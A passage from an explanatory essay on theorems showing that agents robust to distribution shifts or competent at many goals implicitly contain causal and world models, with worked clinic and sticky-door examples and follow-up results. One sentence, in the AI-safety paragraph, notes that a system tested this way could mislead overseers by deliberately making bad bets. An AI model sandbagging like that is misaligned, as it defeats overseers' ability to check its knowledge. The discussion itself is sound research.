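If fever causes infection, the joint probability is P(y) × P(x | y), which gives the same numbers. The two models differ only in what they predict about an *intervention*, in which someone changes a variable from outside. An intervention replaces the table for that variable and leaves the others alone. Statisticians write do(X = 0) for curing everyone. If infection causes fever, this replaces the table for X but not the one for Y, so the chance of fever becomes P(Y = 1 | X = 0), or 0.2. If fever causes infection, the table for Y doesn't involve X, so the chance stays at 0.45.

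Suppose an agent earns £1 if it correctly guesses whether a randomly chosen patient has a fever, without seeing the patient. Someone then infects the whole population. If infection causes fever, the agent should guess "fever", which will be right 70% of the time. If fever causes infection, it should guess "no fever", which will be right 55% of the time. An agent that had learned only from the records would have no way to choose, so it needs other information to keep guessing well after changes like this one.

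### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt's agent makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The environment's variables form a causal network that includes every common cause of the variables in it. The agent may observe some of the variables or none. The outsider knows what the variables are and the utility of every combination of decision and state, but not the network's arrows or probabilities.

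A *distribution shift* in this theorem is an intervention on the environment's variables. To avoid assuming the causal graph in advance, Richens and Everitt use only *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Curing everyone is local because the rule turns both values of X into 0. Swapping the infected and the uninfected is also local, as is moving every object in a picture two pixels to the left. Making fever depend on infection would not be local, and it would make no sense if fever already caused infection, because the causal graph would then contain a loop.

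A single local intervention can change an environment only in limited ways. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives the example of a coin that always lands heads. A fixed rule can leave it as heads or turn it into tails, but can't make the coin fair. The theorem therefore also includes *mixtures*, in which an experimenter picks one of several local interventions at random with chosen probabilities. For example, setting the coin to heads with probability 2/3 and to tails with probability 1/3 gives a coin with those odds. By mixing interventions that fix every variable, an experimenter can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables.

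The agent knows which mixture the experimenter has applied and chooses a policy for it. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment, which has uncertain effects on diseases the doctor can't observe directly. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so they must rely on knowing how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect each other.

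The theorem has two further conditions. First, the agent's decision must not affect any part of the environment that matters for its utility. A guess about a patient's temperature satisfies this condition, but a thermostat's decision doesn't, because it changes the temperature of the room. Second, no single policy can be optimal under every distribution. This excludes tasks like the dial with a reset button, where the regulator never needs to adapt.

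### The three theorems

Regret here is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. (Nayebi uses a ratio instead.) In the example, an agent that guesses "no fever" when 70% of patients have a fever has a regret of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

- **Theorem 1.** For almost all environments that meet the conditions, the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and every probability in it, for all variables that influence the utility directly or indirectly.
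- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly with δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some arrows that stand for weak influences.
- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, anyone who has the exact causal model can calculate an optimal policy for any utility that depends on its variables, after any intervention that replaces their tables. If the probabilities in the model have errors of at most some small ε, the regret of the calculated policies grows linearly with ε.

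Researchers already knew the exact version of Theorem 3. Together, the three theorems imply that good policies for all these shifts contain the same information as a causal model. So even if the agent only bets on fever, an outsider who watches it adapt can learn enough to bet well on infection.

Richens and Everitt present the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby's regulator faces only one fixed distribution of states. The newer theorem improves on this by requiring the agent to respond well to every shift, so that its responses reveal everything in the environment that affects its utility.

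"Almost all" means that if we described each environment by a list of its probabilities and utilities, and drew those numbers at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. One exception is an environment where an infection makes patients' temperatures more variable but leaves the average unchanged, and the agent's utility depends only on the average. Changes in the infection rate then never change the best decision, so the agent's choices can't reveal that infection affects temperature. They could reveal it if infection altered the average even slightly.

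The exclusion may matter more than "zero volume" suggests, because people often design environments with strict rules, such as board games, where many of the probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Drawing from a smooth distribution would not produce such values, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these environments, although its method may still work for any particular game.

### Finding a probability from a switch

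The proof uses the same trick as the bets in the two-state room, but the outsider varies the environment instead of the goal.

Suppose the outsider doesn't know the table for fever and starts with do(X = 0), so that nobody is infected. The agent guesses "no fever". The outsider then mixes this shift with do(Y = 1), which gives everyone a fever and is used with probability *s*. The overall chance of fever is now *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). The agent should switch to "fever" when this reaches 0.5, at *s* = 0.375.

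The outsider sees only the switch but knows that the chance of fever must be 0.5 at that point. If *p* is the chance of fever when nobody is infected, then 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.2.

Repeating the procedure with do(X = 1) gives the chance of fever when everyone is infected. The agent now starts with "fever", so the outsider mixes in do(Y = 0), which prevents fever altogether:

| Shift under study | Mixed with | Guess switches at | Chance of fever under the shift |
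| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody infected, do(X = 0) | Fever for everyone | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Everyone infected, do(X = 1) | Fever for nobody | 0.286 | 0.7 |
| Infection left alone | Fever for everyone | 0.091 | 0.45 |

The first two results differ, so the outsider concludes that infection causes fever. If infection had no effect, both would be 0.45. The outsider then uses the last row to work out how common infection is. If a share *x* of the population is infected, the chance of fever is 0.2(1 − *x*) + 0.7*x*, which equals 0.45 only if *x* is 0.5. The outsider has now recovered the whole causal model, although the agent never saw a patient and was never rewarded for knowing about infections.

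If fever had caused infection, the outsider would have learned only that infection doesn't cause fever. Infection would then not have affected the agent's earnings, and the theorem covers only variables that affect them.

### The general algorithm

The same step works for any set of utilities. Let σ be the shift under study, and let σ′ be an intervention that fixes every variable at values for which a different decision is best. The outsider can always find a suitable σ′ from the utilities, because no decision is best in every state. Let Δ be the difference in expected utility between the new decision and the old one under σ, and Δ′ the difference under σ′. If the mixture uses σ with probability *q*, the agent is indifferent when

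*q*Δ + (1 − *q*)Δ′ = 0

The outsider knows Δ′ from the utilities and estimates the critical value of *q* by asking the agent about many randomly chosen mixtures and counting how often it picks the new decision. The outsider can then calculate Δ = Δ′(1 − 1/*q*). In the first row of the table, *q* is 0.625 and Δ′ is 1, so Δ is −0.6, which is a 20% chance of being right minus an 80% chance.

The outsider then works backwards from the known utility function, which shows which variables affect utility directly. For each of these, the outsider fixes all the other variables, finds Δ and solves for one unknown probability. Changing one of the fixed variables and repeating the procedure shows whether it is a direct cause of the variable being studied. The outsider can then use the table for fever to find the table for infection, as in the last row above, and after that the tables for whatever causes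 infection. If a variable has more than two values, a local intervention can keep one of them and turn all the rest into a single other value, so there is still only one unknown at a time.

Some variables matter only because the agent observes them. A thermometer reading doesn't cause fever, but an agent that sees it will guess better whether a patient has one. To learn how the reading depends on its causes, the outsider hides every other observation from the agent and finds out how the agent's response to the reading changes as the mixture changes.

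The procedure is mainly a proof that the information is there. With ten yes-or-no variables that all affect the utility directly, checking each one against every combination of the others would require finding 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 switch points, and twenty variables would require more than ten million. Richens and Everitt hope researchers will find efficient ways to extract causal models from capable controllers. This could be useful where a system predicts something well that its makers don't understand, although someone would still have to name the relevant variables beforehand.

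### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, because near the switch point the two guesses are almost equally good and choosing the wrong one adds little regret. In the first row of the table, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch at any *s* between about 0.31 and 0.44. The outsider, who assumes that it switches at the right point, could estimate the chance of fever as anything from 0.11 to 0.27. With a regret of up to 0.05 the range is 0.16 to 0.24, and with 0.01 it is about 0.19 to 0.21. The possible error grows roughly linearly with regret, as in Theorem 2.

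Errors of this size can hide a weak cause. If infection raised the chance of fever only from 0.20 to 0.25, an outsider watching an agent with a regret of 0.1 couldn't tell the two probabilities apart. Richens and Everitt's procedure adds an arrow to the graph only when the possible ranges don't overlap, so it can miss weak influences but never adds a false one. If the regret bound is large enough, the outsider learns nothing, since an agent that guesses at random would satisfy it.

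Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They chose the utilities, probabilities and direction of the arrow at random. The simulated agent chose at random when the worse decision was within its regret bound, and otherwise made the best decision. They measured the bound as a percentage of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a bound of 30%, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

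This shows that the method works even with fairly careless agents in a very small world. Richens and Everitt generated the agent's decisions from the true model of each environment, so the result isn't evidence about trained systems.

### Every shift, known in advance

The theorem's main premise is very demanding. The agent must do well after every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including hidden ones. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a detailed commentary, points out that an agent becomes less realistic as the class of interventions it must handle gets broader. Richens and Everitt accept that the premise is strong, but expect that agents that adapt to a narrower range of interventions would still reveal part of the causal model. For example, if the agent in the clinic adapted only to interventions on fever, an outsider could learn that 45% of patients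 normally have a fever, but nothing about the effect of infection.

Another objection in the commentary is that the agent learns of each shift directly. Real agents have to discover changes through their senses, which are part of the environment, whereas this one seems to have an extra sense outside it. One of the paper's authors agreed in a comment that this was unnatural, but said that adapting to unknown shifts is strictly harder. An agent that can adapt without being told of the shifts could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

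The reply is correct, but when agents have to detect shifts for themselves, the theorem applies only if their observations reveal enough about what has changed. In the clinic, an agent that doesn't see the patients and doesn't know about the shift must make the same guess in every case. If it always guesses "no fever", its regret is 0.4 when everyone is infected and 1 when everyone has a fever. Even with a perfect causal model, no agent in that position could meet a useful regret bound.

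A causal model is still useful when the agent doesn't know how its environment has shifted. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) starts with a causal model and plans by keeping probabilities for both the state of the environment and the shift. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a sequence of decisions in which the agent doesn't see the full state.) The framework preserves the mathematical property that standard planning methods for POMDPs rely on. The paper shows what an agent can do with a causal model, but not that an agent needs one.

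The general algorithm requires hiding observations from the agent, which Richens and Everitt count as a local intervention. The commentary makes the smaller point that fixing an observed variable at a constant value would also change everything else that variable influences, so hiding it is another kind of shift the agent must adapt to. Adding this kind of shift seems reasonable when the experimenter controls the agent's inputs.

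### What the outsider brings

The outsider also has to know the agent's utility. Suppose the agent earned £5 for a correct "no fever" and £3 for a correct "fever", and the chance of fever among the uninfected were 0.4. It would switch at the same point as the agent in the table, *s* = 0.375. An outsider who wrongly assumed equal payments would conclude that the chance was 0.2. In this simple case the outsider could find the ratio of the payments by mixing do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0), since the chance of fever is then known exactly. Richens and Everitt take the utility as given.

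The choice of variables matters more. The commentary gives the example of asking a person or a language model about health in terms of diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy, and then again in terms of sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness. If the answers were good enough, the procedure could produce a causal model for either list. Two outsiders could therefore recover different models from the same agent, which is why the commentary calls the term "world model" in the paper's title misleading. A model that belonged to the agent would have its own variables. On this view, the outsider recovers the causal beliefs that the agent's choices imply about the outsider's variables. Whether the agent uses any such model internally is a separate question.

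### Decisions that change the environment

The 2024 theorem excludes agents that affect their surroundings, as most agents people care about do. Richens and Everitt believed that this restriction mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (NeurIPS, 2025). "Mediation" means that the decision influences the utility through the environment.

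The extension works because the outsider can cut the path between the decision and the variable under study. In the worked example, the agent's decision influences a variable B, and the outsider wants to know whether B influences another variable, A. The agent scores 1 if its decision matches A, and 0 otherwise. The outsider fixes B at 0, so the decision can no longer affect A. The method is then the same as in the clinic. The outsider mixes in an intervention that sets A to 1, and the agent's choice switches when that intervention's share reaches 2/7. This means A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0. The same procedure with B fixed at 1 gives a probability of 0.1, so B influences A.

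However, the outsider must know more at the start. In the workshop version that introduced the coin example, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the outsider knows which variables the decision directly affects and the probability tables of those variables. The outsider must also know which variables the agent observes when it decides, any other direct causes of the variables that the decision affects, and all the arrows among these.

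The paper's sprinkler example shows how much the outsider may need to know in advance. The agent sees what month it is and decides whether to water the grass. The month affects the chance of rain, rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the agent's utility depends on whether the grass is wet and whether the sprinkler was on. Under the paper's assumptions, the outsider must already know the whole graph and how rain and the sprinkler affect the grass. The method can then recover how often it rains in each month and how often each month occurs. So for actions with immediate effects, the outsider supplies the part of the model that predicts how the environment responds to the agent. The method can recover only the effects further down the causal chain.

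Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm also uses exactly optimal policies. In an earlier, shorter version of the paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), they described extending the algorithm to low-regret agents as work in progress. Their extension of the original result needs an equivalent of Theorem 2, which covers imperfect agents, before it applies to real systems.

The method extends to several agents and to sequences of decisions. If one agent adapts optimally to every shift, the outsider can give the others any fixed policies that depend on what they observe and treat their decisions as chance variables. The outsider then recovers the causal model from the adaptive agent and uses it to calculate the best policy for each of the others. In one example, two agents share a utility and the second observes a variable Z. In the recovered model, Z has no influence on the utility,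 so the second agent can ignore it.

The later theorem on goals requires success at many tasks rather than adaptation to changes in the environment. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't require the agent to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

### Transportability theory

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim had already developed transportability theory within causal inference. It determines when data from one population and partial knowledge of the causal graph are enough to predict a policy's effects in a different population. In the clinic, it would show that we can't use the records alone to predict fevers after everyone is infected, but that we can once we add the arrow from infection to fever.

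Transportability theory doesn't show that all adaptive agents need a causal model, because it considers only agents that already reason causally, with assumptions about the world in the form of causal graphs. Machine-learning systems have many other built-in tendencies, such as a preference for simple functions, and these might be enough for good decisions without any causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt therefore make no assumptions about how an agent arrives at its policies and consider only whether they are good.

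The theorem implies a limit on what training can achieve. If a method for training policies from data guaranteed low regret after every local shift, anyone could run it on the same data, query the resulting agent and recover the causal model. Such a guarantee is therefore possible only if the data, together with the method's assumptions, are already enough to identify the causal model. The clinic's records don't identify it, because they fit arrows in either direction, so no training method can guarantee good guesses from them without further assumptions.

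Other data can pass the test even if nobody labels it. Suppose a system has to diagnose a disease from the symptoms it causes. If the system also receives the symptoms of patients from places where the disease is more or less common, it can in principle work out that the disease causes the symptoms, because the distribution of symptoms changes with the frequency of the disease. If the symptoms caused the disease instead, directly changing the disease's frequency would not change the distribution of symptoms.

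## The 2025 theorem on achieving many goals

The 2025 theorem is about an agent that has to achieve many different goals in one fixed environment, whereas the 2024 theorem keeps the task fixed and changes the environment. If the agent succeeds often enough at goals that take several steps, an outsider can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the theorem in *General agents need world models*, and the longer version is titled *General agents contain world models*.

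### Goals made of smaller goals

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a sticky door. The robot has two actions, "push" and "back". Each push gets it into the room behind the door with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. "Back" always returns it from the room to the corridor, and does nothing in the corridor. There are only two states, the robot always knows which one it is in, the probabilities never change, and it can get from either state to the other, so the theorem applies.

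The simplest goals name some states or actions and a time, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, such as "eventually push the door from the corridor, and at the next step be in the room". The robot can't retry a sub-goal it has failed, so if its first push doesn't open the door, it fails the whole goal. Its best possible chance of success is therefore 0.3, the chance that one push opens the door. If it could retry, it would push until the door opened and succeed with certainty.

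A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either follow a fixed series of steps to repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot chooses the alternative with the better chance of success. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

An agent meets the theorem's standard for depth *n* with *failure rate* δ if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best any policy could achieve. With δ = 0.1, the robot must get through the door on its first push with probability at least 0.27, and it must reach at least 90% of the best possible probability on every other such goal. This is Nayebi's measure of regret, with the limit applied to each goal separately. The theorem also assumes that the agent never randomises, but it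 assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture and doesn't require it to have consistent preferences.

### The error bound

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. By Theorem 1, the policy of any agent that meets the standard determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error for some values:

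| P | Goal depth *n* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.045 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy reveals the probabilities accurately if it does that well on deep enough goals. Halving the error, though, takes goals about four times as deep.

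The last row shows how little the theorem guarantees about rare events. An error of 0.015 is larger than the transition's probability of 0.01, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions. But the error bound is zero when P is exactly 0 or 1.

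### How the bets reveal a probability

The outsider uses bets like those in the two-state room, and the robot chooses its side of each bet with its first action. If it takes "push" first, it must get through the door on at most *k* of its next ten attempts. If it takes "back" first, it must get through on more than *k*. The first action doesn't count as an attempt.

The number of successes in ten attempts follows a binomial distribution. With P = 0.3, the chances are:

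| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most |

As *k* rises from 0, the best possible agent first bets "at most" when *k* reaches 3, the median number of successes. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 0.3, although the agent would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35.

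The odds depend only on P because the robot can always return to the corridor and has unlimited time to do it. In a larger environment, returning might take many steps with uncertain outcomes, but if every state is reachable from every other, some policy gets back with probability 1. To prove that no policy can beat the binomial odds, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that returns the agent to the starting state immediately. Adding an action can't make the best policy worse, and even with this one the best odds are still binomial. If the robot could break down or lock itself in the room, its bets would also reflect those risks, and the outsider couldn't separate them from P.

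An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. When it bets "at most *k*", its failure rate guarantees that the chance of at most *k* successes is at least (1 − δ) times the chance of more. Since the two chances add up to 1, the chance of at most *k* is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The bet it made just before the switch gives the same limit for the chance of *k* or more successes. For δ = 0 the limit is one half, which describes the median. For the sticky door, it allows the following:

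| Failure rate δ | Possible switch points | Possible estimates of P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The general bound follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The probability that a quantity is at least *t* standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + *t*²), and the same holds below the mean. If that probability is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), then *t*² can't be more than 1/(1 − δ). So with *N* attempts, the switch point is within √(*N*P(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of successes, *N*P. Dividing by *N* gives the error in the estimate. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one to push the door and one for the result, and the opening action uses one more, so *N* attempts need a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1. Replacing *N* with (*n* − 1)/2 gives the formula in the theorem. In this example, with ten attempts and δ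 = 0.5, the formula allows an error of 0.20, twice the worst case in the table.

The theorem is stated for agents that succeed at every goal up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that this is a tiny fraction of the total, which grows doubly exponentially with depth. The outsider can also start with a middle value of *k* and halve the range after each answer, which takes only four questions for ten attempts.

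The number of transitions is a bigger obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An environment described by ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 states and, with two actions, more than two million combinations. The outsider must also be able to list the states, because the goals refer to them. As in the 2024 theorem, the outsider supplies the terms used to describe the model.

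### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless for goals of depth 1, which could mean either that agents pursuing such goals don't need a model or that the proof fails to detect it. Richens and colleagues settle the question with Theorem 2, which covers *myopic* agents, whose goals specify only which states they should be in immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

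The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no set of choices can rule out any value of them.

The conclusion hardly changes if actions make a tiny difference instead of none. In the two-state room, the four stored answers would still be best if turning on the heater raised the chance of warming a cold room only from 0.497 to 0.503.

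An agent with only one objective doesn't need a full model of its environment, even if it looks many steps ahead. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about* considers an agent that maximises a state-dependent reward over many steps. It measures how much an observer who initially considers all transition probabilities equally likely would learn from seeing the agent's optimal policy. If the policy depends only on the current state, the observer learns log₂ of the number of actions, in bits, for each state. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. For 20 states and 5 actions the total is about 46 bits, whereas specifying even one probability exactly can take infinitely many.

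A single "eventually" goal also reveals little about the transition probabilities. With unlimited time, an agent that knows only which transitions are possible can reach any state, however unlikely each step is. To reveal the probabilities, the goals must make the agent compare uncertain sequences, and there must be enough goals to narrow the range of possible values.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent moved at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from those steps, and planned with the estimates. The researchers trained ten agents for each number of steps. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices.

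They used a simpler bet than the one in the proof. For the sticky door, the robot would choose between failing on ten pushes in a row, which has a chance of 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, and succeeding on *k* in a row. Two successes in a row have a chance of 0.09 and three have 0.027, so the robot switches to the ten failures at *k* = 3. The outsider takes the halfway point, 2.5, and solves P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10, which gives an estimate of P = 0.28 for the chance that a push succeeds.

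The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Steps of experience | Test goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

For any one agent, deeper test goals reduce the error at first but make almost no difference beyond a depth of about 100. The agent's experience affects the error more, and agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues report that the error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth at which an agent's average regret was 0.04, the rate expected from the theorem.

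The errors probably level off because the procedure has by then recovered the agent's own estimates, including their mistakes. In 10,000 steps an agent can try each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. The observed frequency of an outcome with probability 0.2 would then be wrong by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error of 0.031 in the table.

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.5 and the agent estimates it at 0.55. If the agent must choose between 100 successes in a row and 75 failures in a row, it calculates that the successes are slightly more likely. In fact they are about 33 million times less likely, so its failure rate on this goal is almost exactly 1. But the outsider sees the agent's choice switch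 between 74 and 75 failures, and from this recovers a probability of about 0.55, which is off by only 0.05.

Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem holds if we measure the agent's performance against its own model of the world instead of the real world. The procedure then returns the agent's model. This version assumes that the agent has a model and mostly acts in line with it, as the agents in the experiment did by design. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices, even with agents that break the theorem's conditions, but not that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

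### Agents trained without a model

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, tested agents that train on several goals and never store transition probabilities. The agents learn *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less.

The Q-values must be consistent with each other in a way that depends on the environment. Suppose that, for some goal, arriving in a warm room is worth 5 and arriving in a cold one is worth 2, including all later rewards. If the agent has learned that switching the heater on in a cold room is worth 4.4, then the chance *p* of warming the room must satisfy 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 4.4, so *p* is 0.8. Each possible next state has an unknown probability and each goal provides one equation, so having as many goals as states is enough to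 find the probabilities if the equations are independent.

When nothing is random, one goal can be enough to work out where each action leads, because the value of an action must match the value of the single state it leads to. This fails if two states have the same value. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, for example, all squares at the same distance from the exit are worth the same, so which of them a move leads to can't be worked out from the values.

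In three versions of a small grid world with increasing randomness, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with 1, 4 and 20 goals. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, they recovered a model from an agent trained on four position goals. Policies they then trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the original agent had not been trained to do. The better an agent performed, the more accurate its recovered model was, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

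This is better evidence than the 2025 experiment that an agent can learn the dynamics of its environment without a built-in model. But the method uses the agent's learned values, not just its choices, and it requires the reward functions. It also does not show whether the agent itself could use this information for new goals, since Letcher and colleagues had to extract the model and train new policies in it.

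### One failure rate for every goal

The theorem requires an agent to stay within the same maximum failure rate on every goal it covers, however easy or hard. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this is unrealistic because real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In web tasks, for example, success often depends on one critical step, such as logging in, and not knowing other parts of the site does no harm. A worst-case standard treats not knowing the critical step the same as not knowing those other parts.

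They prove that if an agent isn't optimal and its actions depend only on the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns a fixed depth. The result depends on the agent having no memory, which means it can't count how many times it has pushed the door. An agent with memory could stay within a fixed failure rate at every depth by making only harmless mistakes, such as sometimes choosing the worse of two nearly equal bets.

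The 2025 theorem itself leads to a similar conclusion for most agents with memory. If an agent kept a failure rate below 1 at every depth, the outsider could calculate the transition probabilities to any precision. An agent that plans with slightly wrong estimates must therefore fail badly on some deep enough goal, as in the example with 100 successes.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. The agent chooses between getting through the door exactly *r* times and exactly *r* + 1 times. With P = 0.3 and ten attempts, three successes are more likely than either two or four, so P must be between 3/11 and 4/11. The agent needs a failure rate below 0.5 only on goals about that transition, and the error is at most

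1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

where *n* is now the number of attempts. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.043 with 50 attempts, compared with 0.075 from the 2025 theorem. But the second term doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so the error bound never falls below 0.031, whereas the older bound is down to 0.017 after 1,000 attempts. The newer result is therefore better for shallow goals and worse for deep ones.

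Another limitation is that the certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's bets are consistent with it. This helps testers find out which parts of a known environment an agent understands, but it doesn't help them learn about an environment they don't understand.

### Whether there is a way round the model

Richens and colleagues say their theorem rules out a "model-free" path to general agents. They argue against Brooks that a key reason for avoiding models disappears if an agent has to learn one anyway.

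This is right about what an agent must learn, but the theorem doesn't constrain how the agent is trained. A developer can still use model-free training, and if the resulting agent is capable enough, its policy will determine the transition probabilities. Brooks's robots are also outside the theorem's scope, because avoiding chair legs and wandering around an office don't require comparing seven successes in ten with eight.

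Like the 2024 theorem, this one limits what training can achieve, since no agent can meet the standard if the available data is not enough to learn the environment's dynamics. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent in such an environment would need to keep learning as it acts, at a pace limited by how fast it can interact with the world.

They also see a use in AI safety. Some proposals for checking an AI system's plans need an accurate model of its environment, which people may not have where the system knows more than they do. An outsider could in principle extract the model from the system, and the estimates would improve as the system became more capable. Even in theory, this would work only if the system tried to achieve the outsider's test goals, since it could mislead the outsider by deliberately making bad bets.

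Richens and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not show what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Later theorems address that question. The procedure can also underestimate an agent's knowledge, because an agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Examining the agent's internal workings could then reveal more than its choices do.

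### New goals and new environments

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* treats competence at new goals and in changed environments as separate dimensions of generality. Richens and colleagues argue that changed environments require strictly more knowledge than new goals do, because transition probabilities don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

Suppose a doctor chooses each patient from one of two wards, and the state of the environment is whether the latest patient has an infection and whether they have a fever. Ward A has the same proportions as the clinic in the previous section:

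| | Neither | Fever only | Infection only | Both | Any fever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Ward B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

These are the transition probabilities for the two actions. A doctor who knows them can pursue any goal as well as possible. The doctor should choose ward A to see a patient with both conditions next, and ward B to see one with a fever. The best choices for goals about long sequences of patients also depend only on these eight numbers, so the doctor doesn't need to know which condition causes the other.

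Now suppose that someone infects everyone in both wards, and the doctor still wants a patient with a fever. As in the clinic, the share of ward A's patients with a fever rises to 70% if infection causes fever and stays at 45% if fever leads to infection. In ward B it is 50% either way, so the doctor should switch to ward A if infection causes fever and stay with ward B if it doesn't. Before the change, the transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so even a perfect record on goals wouldn't show that the doctor could handle it.

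The claim that new environments demand strictly more applies to agents facing the same dynamics. It doesn't follow directly from the two theorems, because they concern different kinds of agent. The agent in the 2024 theorem makes one decision that has no effect on its environment, so it can adapt perfectly to every shift without knowing anything about the consequences of its actions. The 2025 theorem recovers knowledge of those consequences.

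Transition probabilities do contain some causal information, because they specify how the next state depends on the agent's action. The doctor therefore knows the effect of choosing ward A instead of ward B. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to achieve many goals, and suggest that different abilities may require different amounts.

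## Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that always sees the full state, never randomises, and stays within a fixed failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Most real systems don't meet these conditions, so a critic could accept the proof and still doubt that any real agent must contain a world model. Several results from 2026 drop the assumptions one at a time.

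### Agents that toss coins

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise. Suppose the robot at the sticky door bets "at most *k*" with probability *q* and "more than *k*" otherwise. If the chance of at most *k* successes is F, the robot wins its bet with probability *q*F + (1 − *q*)(1 − F). To meet the standard, that probability must be at least (1 − δ) times the larger of F and 1 − F.

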